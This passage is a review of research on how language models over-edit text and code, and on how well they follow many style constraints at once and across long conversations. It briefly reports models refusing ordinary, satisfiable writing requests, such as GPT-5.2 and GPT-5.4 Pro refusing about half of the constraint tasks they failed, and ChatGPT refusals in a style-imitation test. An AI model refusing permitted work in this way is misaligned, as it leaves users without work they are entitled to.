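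A benchmark that counts these refusals as failures would rank ChatGPT below Gemini at imitating King without comparing their prose. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test by removing refusals before calculating scores.

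## Asked for a light edit, do models leave the rest alone?

Someone who asks a model to fix the grammar in an email usually expects the same email back without the mistakes. Over-editing means changing more of a text than the instruction called for, from swapping a synonym to adding a new argument. Chang and colleagues measured one form of it: side effects, such as a text becoming more formal when the user only wanted it harder to read.

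People can often disagree about whether an edit went too far. Grammar correction leaves less room for disagreement. For example, "She have the figures" needs only one word changed.

### Correcting the grammar and nothing else

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of correction. A minimal edit makes only the changes that remove errors, while a fluency edit also makes the text read as if a native speaker wrote it. Language models are very good at fluency edits. When the task calls for a minimal edit, they tend to over-edit, which the field usually calls overcorrection. They replace correct words with synonyms and rephrase sentences that were clumsy but not wrong.

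To score a minimal edit, researchers compare the model's changes with a human annotator's. Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the annotator's, and recall is the share of the annotator's changes that the model made. Overcorrection lowers precision. The standard score, F0.5, combines the two:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose an email contains four errors. One model makes six changes: three fix errors and three replace words that were fine. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.75 and its F0.5 is 0.54. A more cautious model makes two changes, both correct. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F0.5 is 0.83. The cautious model scores higher because F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall. The main benchmarks use essays by people learning English, and a false correction could teach a learner something wrong.

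On one of these benchmarks, BEA-2019, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.91 out of 100 when the prompt asked for minimal edits. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) cites this result from a study by Türker and Eryiğit. A version of Gemma 2, an older, openly available model, scored 78.70 after Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task.

Part of the fine-tuning taught Gemma to leave text alone. Earlier systems corrected too little, so their developers often removed error-free sentences from the training data. Staruch and colleagues added more of them. For each pair such as "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat", they added another with the correct sentence as both input and answer. In a test with a smaller Gemma 2, precision was 61% after training only on sentences with errors, 69% with the existing error-free sentences included, and 71% with the added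 pairs. Recall fell from 59% to 53%. Their best model was instead trained only on correct sentences in a final stage.

### What better prompts achieve

Karpo and Chernodub tried to get the same restraint from prompts alone, using six commercial models and one open model. They first asked the models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, then told them to make the smallest possible edit and not to paraphrase or improve the style. The stricter instructions raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose score barely changed. However, recall fell by 6 to 22 points, so the models also left more real errors uncorrected.

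Next, Karpo and Chernodub listed 25 categories of permitted edits, such as verb tense, spelling and missing articles, each with a short example. Adding the list to a prompt that already contained sample corrections helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus gained only about half a point. The other four commercial models did worse with it. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the strongest models treat the list as a limit on what they may change, while for the others it is just noise.

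Sending many sentences in one request also made the models edit less. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time, and 51% when it received 120 at once. The reason is unclear. Precision rose and recall fell, so F0.5 changed little for the strongest models.

Finally, Karpo and Chernodub had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the prompts. It studied a model's errors, proposed one change to the prompt, and kept the change only if the score rose. They tested about a hundred candidate prompts for each model they tuned. The resulting prompt for Gemini replaced the 25 categories with a plain-language list of what to fix and what to leave alone. It also had five examples, one of which needed no edit.

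These are the results on BEA-2019, with recall mostly calculated from the other two figures:

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain request | 53 | 74 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, minimal-edit instruction | 63 | 71 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, minimal-edit instruction, examples and 25 categories | 74 | 68 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved prompt | 82 | 66 | 78.3 |
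| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 82 | 67 | 78.7 |

A general-purpose model can therefore make minimal edits almost as well as a model trained for the purpose. A precise list of permitted edits seems to help when it is short and plain, and matches what the annotators would accept. But the search for better prompts used thousands of annotated sentences from the same collection as the test, so the prompts may have led the models to copy those annotators' habits as well as to edit less. On another collection of learner essays, the improved prompts slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

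*When Less is More*, from the CASS research centre at Lancaster University, reports that an off-the-shelf model kept overcorrecting however carefully the researchers worded their instructions. Fine-tuning on about 500 good examples gave them most of the improvement they wanted. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), an instruction to avoid both overcorrection and undercorrection made the results worse.

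Another remedy is to have the model correct the same sentence several times and keep only the changes that recur, as in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026). This raised F0.5 and made the results less dependent on the wording of the prompt. It probably works because the model tends to fix a real error the same way each time but varies its changes when they are a matter of taste.

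### Is the annotator always right?

F0.5 counts any change that differs from the annotator's as a mistake, even if it is valid. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 such changes made by a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Two model judges compared each with the annotator's version, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. They preferred GPT-4o's version in 36% of cases and the annotator's in 26%, and rated the two equally valid in 38%. Rozovskaya and Roth (2026), in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, scored models against the closest valid correction instead of a fixed one. Scored this way, GPT-4 outperformed older specialised systems in almost every language they tested.

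The scores therefore exaggerate how often models make bad corrections. They may exaggerate over-editing less, because a good change can still be unnecessary. Labib and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o that had already learned to limit its edits through fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower on the development sentences. Even with fine-tuning, more than half of the adjectives and adverbs it inserted were absent from the annotator's version.

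### Essays and their authors' own revisions

There is no agreed minimal edit for a whole essay, so Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared models' edits with students' own revisions. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments.

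The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tried five kinds of edit: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, a completion of the essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion of its ideas.

The models changed the essays far more than the students did. One measure compares how often each word appears before and after the revision, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The models also made the essays more alike, whereas the students changed theirs in different ways.

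Abdulhai and colleagues report similar results for "minimal" edits. The models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. But the prompt for these edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length and didn't ask for a light edit, so a model that replaced most of the sentences was following the prompt.

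The grammar edits are a better test, because that prompt asked the model to revise the essay for grammar. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed a student's conclusion:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Student | "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready" |

The model removed the student's tentative "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison, so the sentence now gives an argument for self-driving cars as the reason America isn't ready for them. No grammatical error in the original called for either change.

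The models were also given the expert's comments, many of which asked for changes to the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning, so an instruction to fix the grammar was ambiguous. But the comments alone do not explain why the models' general revisions were so extensive. The students had the same comments and were free to change whatever they liked, yet they changed much less.

The comparison is less useful for grammar edits, because nobody asked the students to correct only the grammar. Students may also ignore good advice because they are short of time, so a smaller revision isn't always better. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for grammar edits without supplying the comments, the models changed the essays far less. The grammar test may therefore measure how models handle conflicting instructions as much as whether they can make a light edit.

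In a separate trial, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them had access to GPT-4o mini. Compared with people who had no access, those who used it heavily felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Their essays were also more likely to be neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

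### Keeping the author's voice

A writer's voice comes partly from small habits, such as using contractions or starting sentences with "so". In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested whether these habits survive when a model revises a personal story. The study used 300 first-person narratives averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking about their lives. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story three times, producing 2,700 rewrites.

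The three prompts asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. None asked for a light edit, so large changes aren't necessarily over-editing. The study is more useful for showing which changes models make by default and whether asking them to keep the voice prevents those changes.

Van Nuenen measured 13 features of each text. The size of a change is the difference between the averages before and after, divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary:

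d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

With the first prompt, each of the 13 features moved in the same direction for all three models. The average size of the change was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 0.8 counts as large by convention. Averaged across the models, contractions fell by 31% and a measure of varied vocabulary rose by 53%. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to "rewrite" instead of "improve" made little difference.

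The changes moved the stories towards a polished, moderately formal style. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already fairly formal. In one story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds much calmer.

The rewrites also lost many of the features that distinguished one story from another. Van Nuenen had a program match each rewrite to the most similar of the 300 originals, using features such as letter patterns and word length. It found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with the 0.3% expected from guessing.

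Asking models to keep the voice reduced the average change by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Most features still moved in the same direction as they did without that request. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which changed direction for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it takes away. Asking models to keep the writer's voice more than halved the changes in emotional words and word length, but made little difference to the loss of first-person pronouns and common function words such as "the" and "of". Contractions were an exception, since the models mostly stopped removing them when given this instruction. Models may identify contractions as part of someone's voice but miss subtler habits.

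Asking a model to preserve the narrator's voice can also backfire. In one story, the narrator sees that a stranger online has adopted an insulting name, and says simply that they became worried. Given this instruction, Claude wrote, "Something inside me shifted." It seems to have treated "voice" as a literary style rather than the way this person writes.

The 13 features are only indirect measures of voice, and readers might not notice some of the changes. Van Nuenen also chose features that earlier research had linked to style, so even though all 13 changed, other aspects of a text may not. But the result held for three companies' models and several kinds of story, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model.

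### Did the meaning change?

The studies by Abdulhai and van Nuenen appear to disagree. Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models change what a text means. Van Nuenen found that rewrites stayed close to their originals, with average similarity scores from 0.84 (Gemini) to 0.90 (GPT-5.4), and concluded that the models mostly changed the form and kept the content. Both studies used the embedding model MiniLM for at least some of their measurements.

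Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different comparisons. Van Nuenen compared the scores with the average for pairs of unrelated stories, which was 0.22. By that standard, almost any recognisable rewrite keeps the content. Abdulhai and colleagues used the writers' own revisions, a much stricter standard. Suppose a writer's revision scores 0.97 for similarity to the draft, a model's scores 0.87, and a stranger's essay scores 0.22. The model's revision is much closer to the draft than the stranger's essay is, but more than four times as far from it as the writer's own revision.

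The tasks differed too. One of van Nuenen's prompts told the models to preserve the meaning, while the comments that Abdulhai and colleagues supplied often asked for changes to the argument.

Neither set of embedding scores can establish whether the meaning changed, because such scores mostly reflect wording and can miss a reversal. The strongest evidence that it did change therefore comes from individual examples, such as the reversed comparison in the student's conclusion.

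Van Nuenen's examples also include changes to the content. In the story about the stranger online, the narrator felt "the purest form of happiness" after making someone's day better. Claude's version adds that the feeling was not pride or a sense of accomplishment, which the narrator never said. Across the collection, the rewrites used fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns, so readers may learn less about why the narrators acted as they did.

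So models probably tend to keep the topic and the main events but sometimes change a claim, a reason or how sure the writer sounds. The published figures do not show how often they make these changes, because neither study checked the rewrites claim by claim.

### Editing a model's draft back

People can also try to put their own voice back afterwards. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people on personal writing tasks such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, participants supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves. For others, they wrote the whole text. The researchers then measured how similar the texts were in style, using a model trained to recognise authors.

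Editing made the drafts more like the participant's unassisted writing and less like the model's, and moved them closer to that participant's style than to other people's. But the edited drafts were still more similar to the model's writing than to the participant's own. They were also more similar to other people's edited drafts than to the participant's unassisted writing, so parts of the model's style evidently remained after everyone's edits.

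Participants did not seem to notice this. On average, they rated their edited drafts as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. Their ratings of how much a text sounded like them correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). Perhaps they overlooked the remaining signs of the model's style, or the measurement picked up features that do not matter to them.

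In some of the more successful edits that Baumler and colleagues examined, people changed "assistance" to "help", switched to British spelling, cut flowery phrases and sometimes introduced what looked like typos. A model told to improve a text would probably remove such irregularities.

The measured gap may be larger than the real one because the drafts and the unassisted texts were about different things. Participants also invented the details and never sent the letters, so they may have taken less care than they would with a real apology. Because o4-mini wrote these drafts from scratch, the results don't show how well people can recover their voice after a model edits their own writing. Someone who still has the original can copy their own sentences back.

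### Inability or misreading?

Models might over-edit because they can't make small changes, or because they take "fix this" to mean "make this as good as you can". Researchers can use code to separate these explanations, since they can introduce a bug whose smallest fix is known and run tests to check whether a model's version works.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 short Python functions. They added one or two small faults to each, so the smallest repair was to reverse them. In half the cases, that meant changing a single word or symbol. They then measured how much more the model had changed than it needed to:

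excess = share of the code the model changed − share the smallest repair changes

In a function with 100 words and symbols, if the smallest repair replaces one and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

Many models that fixed the code also rewrote much of it. In one case, the fix required changing a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly extra checks and code to handle unusual data. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

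Zhu and colleagues then added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. They compared 50 settings, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. The clause reduced the excess in every setting, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

For GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which made small repairs from the start, hardly changed. These are the newest models in any of the studies here, but they are older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

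The measure seems sound. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs and almost always considered the one with the smaller excess more faithful to the original. Reviewers checked 100 repairs with a large excess. About 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary changes, and the others were reasonable alternative repairs.

Misreading of the request must explain a good part of the over-editing, because one extra clause couldn't have helped if the models were unable to make smaller repairs. The original request to "fix and complete" the function was also easy to misread, since someone could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add checks.

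Still, about two thirds of the excess remained after the models were told to preserve the code. Extended reasoning reduced it for some models and increased it for others, and larger models did not consistently make smaller repairs. Zhu and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of faults that were absent from the training, without harming the model's general coding ability. The remaining over-editing therefore looks more like a result of how models are trained than a fixed limit on what they can do.

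The habit may come from preference training, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. People comparing two edits of someone else's text may well choose the more polished one, since they can't know which rough phrases the author wanted to keep.

The results for prose fit this account. Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. The clause about preserving code had a similar effect, although the two measures are too different to compare directly. But restraint is probably harder in prose, because a fault in code has a definite location, whereas a model editing prose has to guess which features matter to the author. A chat model that returns a whole email also has to write out every sentence again, and can inadvertently alter any of them. Asking for a list of suggested changes avoids that risk, because the original text stays the same until the user accepts one.

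## How many rules can a model keep at once, and for how long?

A request to make an email less curt usually comes with two or three constraints, but a company's style guide may contain dozens, and the company expects its chatbot to follow them in every answer. Each extra rule, paragraph or turn of conversation gives a model another chance to make a mistake.

### Most of the rules or all of them

A model can follow most of its instructions and still rarely write an answer that follows them all. Two measures capture the difference:

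per-constraint pass rate = constraints met / constraints set

joint pass rate = answers that meet all their constraints / all answers

Suppose a model writes two emails with four constraints each. One email meets all four and the other meets three. The per-constraint pass rate is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the joint pass rate is 50%. The joint rate matters more to someone who wants to send the email without checking it.

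In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured both rates for 15 models as the number of constraints rose from 1 to 12. Programs checked all 36 types of constraint, so the test covers only hard constraints. One sample request is for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

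Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate fell gradually. For k constraints, it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint left the rate at about 92% of its previous level. With eight constraints, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or about 41%. Vasileva fitted it to the results for one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the results for 9 to 12 to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The joint pass rate fell much faster. It was about 71% with one constraint, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

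### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent: breaking one rule hardly changes a model's chance of breaking another. If failures were fully independent and each constraint had a 41% chance of being met, a model would meet all eight 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸), but the actual rate was about 70 times higher.

Averaging over unequal models explains part of this. If one model met each constraint 80% of the time and another 2% of the time, their average would be 41%. If failures were independent, the first would meet all eight constraints 16.8% of the time and the second almost never, for an average joint rate of 8.4%. The 15 real models differ less. Raising each model's pass rate at eight constraints to the eighth power, then averaging, gives about 1.5%.

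Constraints of unequal difficulty can have a similar effect, but only if the easy ones tend to appear in the same requests. Random draws would not group them this way. However, Vasileva's software rejected about 82% of the eight-constraint combinations as contradictory, and the remaining ones may include more sets of easy constraints than random draws would produce.

The models' failures also seem to come in clusters. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met each one 80.2% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have met all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. An answer can fail many checks at once. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count, and a refusal breaks nearly every rule. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable requests they failed.

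Vasileva measured how strongly failures on pairs of constraints were correlated within each model. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the combined effect of weak correlations grows with the number of constraints. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, with that correlation between every pair, eight constraints that each pass 41% of the time would all pass about 0.5% of the time, six times as often as if they were independent.

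The correlations also bear on a practical claim. Vasileva argues that no choice of rules can soften the decline, because almost no pairs have a negative correlation. But a positive correlation is the helpful kind. If two constraints each have pass rate p and correlation φ, then

chance of meeting both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If a model meets each of two unrelated constraints 50% of the time, it meets both 25% of the time. If success on the two is correlated at 0.5, that rises to 37.5%. One pair with about that correlation was an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Getting the sentence count right is also part of writing the acrostic. Related rules may therefore be easier to combine than unrelated ones, though getting the model to follow each rule more reliably would help more.

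### Differences between models and rules

The models differed widely. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the joint pass rate was below half:

| Model | Per-constraint rate, one constraint | Per-constraint rate, eight constraints | Joint rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
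| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. All of them are older than the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5.2 fell below half at two constraints, and the gap between it and GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models may well do better.

Some scores partly reflect a problem with the test's format. Models had to put the final answer between two markers. The programs checked only the text between them or, if the markers were missing, the whole response, including any reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. A model could therefore write a correct essay and fail because its reasoning contained a forbidden letter. Vasileva fairly counts this as a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence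 of how many style rules those models can handle.

Compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about particular words and letters. Models managed the acrostic 99% of the time when it was the only constraint, but 50% of the time across the whole test. Compliance with a ban on one particular word fell from 98% to 90%, and with a ban on digits from 99% to 83%. Unlike avoiding a single word, writing an acrostic requires a model to keep track of how every sentence begins.

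The programs also gave partial credit. For example, an answer with 48 words instead of the required 50 fails but scores about 0.96. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of answers complied fully. When the task was to reproduce a set of facts in JSON, the two figures were almost equal, at 67.9% and 67.7%. As constraints were added, compliance tended to fall fastest for rules with a large gap between the two figures.

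Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that models understand a rule but can't keep following it. But partial credit is weak evidence of understanding. Most letters in an English paragraph are not "d", so a model that ignored a ban on "d" would probably still get most of the credit.

Full compliance can be misleading too. One task was to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted words and made corrections, but two of the three pairs of sentences that should have matched in length still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed the automated check by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which an editor would reject.

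### Requests that can't be met

Users sometimes give conflicting instructions, especially when they add a request to a standing instruction. Vasileva tested models with requests that no text could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, which confirms that the checking programs were not too lenient.

The models were consistent about which rule they broke. They usually included the required word and ignored the ban on the letter. When one rule required digits and another banned them, they usually obeyed the ban. They also followed a rule to alternate short and long sentences more often than a rule to make each sentence longer than the last, perhaps because alternating lengths are closer to ordinary prose. Some of these comparisons rest on only three prompts, so the results may not hold more widely.

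### Planning, checking and trying again

Asking a model to plan before writing did not help in Vasileva's tests of three models. GPT-5.5 fell below half at seven constraints with a plan and at eight without one. Raising the limit on response length helped more. With a higher limit and no planning instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit was four times higher.

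Asking the model to check and revise its own answer raised DeepSeek's overall joint pass rate by 11.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 3.7, but did nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Vasileva also had three models write five answers and counted a success if any one of them met every constraint. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in five = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

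If attempts failed independently, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 predicted under that assumption. The five answers were nearly always different from each other, but they tended to fail on the same requests. Retrying raised the number of constraints a model could handle by one or two. It also requires a way to pick out the successful answer, as best-of-N sampling does.

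### Seventy-five hard constraints and five soft ones

In *ULTRABENCH*, Yun, Peng and Shang (2025) test what happens to tone when a request contains many other rules. Their requests average about 75 hard constraints and five soft ones. The researchers started from real web pages, listed properties such as sentence counts and names, and edited the pages to add more such properties. GPT-4.1 then described each page's theme, situation, style, tone and use of examples. Because the constraints came from an existing text, at least one text could satisfy them all.

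These are the per-constraint pass rates when a model received the whole list at once:

| Model | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 67.6% |

No model met all the hard constraints at once, but a model can fail this test while meeting most of the constraints. A model that met each of 75 constraints 95% of the time, independently, would meet them all only about 2% of the time. At 80%, it would do so about once in 18 million attempts.

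Soft constraints held up well in the better models, much as positive language did in the 20-constraint requests that Purpura and colleagues used. A tone applies to the whole text and can be met in many ways, so other rules may rarely conflict with it. But the judge was a language model, probably GPT-4.1, which would have been grading its own responses. It also answered only yes or no, so it could have missed cases where the other rules weakened the tone.

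Grouping the constraints by kind raised GPT-4.1's score on the hard ones from 80.3% to 84.3%. Writing a plan first lowered it slightly, in line with Vasileva's result. Smaller models followed constraints near the end of the list a little more often than those near the start. Vasileva found no consistent effect of position with up to 12 constraints, so position may matter only in long lists.

Yun and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's mistakes were mostly failed attempts to follow a rule, such as writing the wrong number of words. Llama more often left a rule out, particularly when the rules arrived over several turns. Spreading the rules over three turns reduced the soft-constraint score of another small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, from 84.6% to 26.1%, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

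Training on these crowded requests improved compliance with hard constraints but reduced compliance with soft ones. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 70.8% to 75.9% on hard constraints and fell from 83.0% to 58.5% on soft ones.

### Fifty turns later

A user who writes "keep your answers snarky" at the start of a conversation expects the tone to last. *SEQUOR*, from May 2026, tests whether models keep following such instructions in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. In each one, an invented person asks a series of everyday questions, and a model judge checks every answer against the constraints in force at that point. *SEQUOR* leaves out constraints that three judge models often disagreed about, such as "Write a creative response", so it doesn't test the vaguest style requests.

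Eleven models took part, and all of them became less reliable as the conversation went on. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. This is how far the share of fully compliant answers fell between the first turn and the last:

| When the constraints arrived | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | over 11% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at a time, up to three | 63% | 40% |
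| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The large fall in the third row is partly inevitable because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. But even when both groups had three constraints, the models did worse if they had received them one at a time. A user with several lasting preferences may therefore get better results by stating them together.

When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. After each replacement, however, it fell faster than it had at the start. The age of an instruction seems to matter more than the length of the conversation, so repeating the instruction from time to time would probably help, although *SEQUOR* did not test that.

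Some of the decline may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest part of a conversation when it became too long for the model to read in full, and that part could include the instruction itself. This can't explain the results in the last row, where every active constraint was at most about 15 turns old. The judge wrongly rejected some good answers, but that probably doesn't explain the decline either, because a constant error rate would lower the scores for early and late turns alike.

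The better models have less trouble with shorter conversations. *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, adds instructions over three turns. GPT-5-mini got all three turns right in 96% of conversations, GPT-5 in 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 87%. Some other models started well and then got worse. Sabiá-3.1, which specialises in Portuguese, fell from 97% in the first turn to 70% in the third.

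A system prompt can help a model keep going for more turns. *One Battle After Another* (2025), another test with many turns, removed a system prompt that explained what the task required. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 15.6 to 11.0 on one measure of how many turns a model keeps going, but Llama 4 did slightly better on a measure of robustness. The prompt described the task rather than a style, so these results may not apply to a rule about tone.

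### The ban on em dashes

Many readers now take the em dash, the long dash used to set off a phrase, as a sign of AI writing, and banning it has become a common standing instruction. The rule looks easy to follow, since it concerns one character that has plenty of alternatives.

In Vasileva's test, models obeyed a ban on one particular word about 90% of the time. But few texts need any particular word, whereas a model with a habit of using dashes may be inclined to use one wherever a sentence could pause, and a ban on dashes has to outweigh that habit every time. Vasileva's ban on a common letter created a similar problem, and models obeyed it only about half the time. Most violations in the text itself came in the first fifth of the answer, so forgetting the rule was probably not the main cause.

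In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal explains that banning the em dash pushes a model away from its most probable phrasings. Em dash use varies greatly between models, depending on how their developers trained them.

For a long time, ChatGPT often used em dashes even when users told it not to. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an improvement in November 2025. He wrote that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users put the ban in their custom instructions, a setting for preferences that should apply to every chat. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes a more cautious post by the company, which described ChatGPT as "now better" at avoiding the dash when given this instruction. Without it, the dashes would remain.

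A test from March 2026 supports part of the claim. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had models write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Four of the models wrote them under three conditions: with no style instruction, with an instruction to avoid formatting such as headings and bullet points, and with an added sentence, "Do not use em dashes." These are the numbers of em dashes per 1,000 words:

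| Model | No instruction | No formatting | No formatting or em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

The ban on dashes worked completely for the two newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 is the more informative case because it used dashes heavily by default, while GPT-5.4 already used few. For comparison, eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

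GPT-4.1 cut its dashes by two thirds, which is substantial but would not satisfy a user who wanted none. If the remaining dashes fell at random, the share of texts without any would be

e^(−dashes per 1,000 words × length in thousands of words)

Under the ban, GPT-4.1 has an estimated 73% chance of writing an 80-word email with no dashes, but only a 2% chance for a 1,000-word essay. Dashes probably cluster in some essays, so the true share of clean essays may be higher. Still, a rate of slips too low for most people to notice in emails can put at least one in nearly every long document.

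The rate itself may also rise with length. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 used about 65 dashes in three essays despite the ban. That is 6.97 per 1,000 words, nearly twice its rate in the shorter essays. Claude Opus 4.6 still used none. Three topics are too few to be sure that length caused the increase.

Ocal told Drucker in June 2026 that the default behaviour had not changed much, because the training data had not. Freeburg's figures suggest otherwise for OpenAI's models, since without any instruction GPT-5.4 used far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1. But Freeburg tested the models directly, without a system prompt, and they may behave differently inside ChatGPT.

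That difference also limits what the test can confirm about OpenAI's announcement. Freeburg put the ban in the same message as the request for an essay and counted the dashes in a single answer. Custom instructions have to work across many chats, alongside the user's other preferences and long after the user typed them. The results from *SEQUOR* suggest that this is harder, although the best model it tested was small and inexpensive, and stronger models may follow instructions for longer.

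Developers who need a guarantee can have software block the character while the model writes, or replace it afterwards. Neither method works for a standing instruction such as "don't sound condescending", because no list of forbidden characters or words would cover it.

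## What does obeying a style rule cost the rest of the answer?

A model can obey a ban on one character completely, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with em dashes in Freeburg's test. But counting dashes doesn't measure anything else about the essay. If a model obeyed the ban by leaving out half of what it would otherwise have written, the essay would still pass an automated check for dashes.

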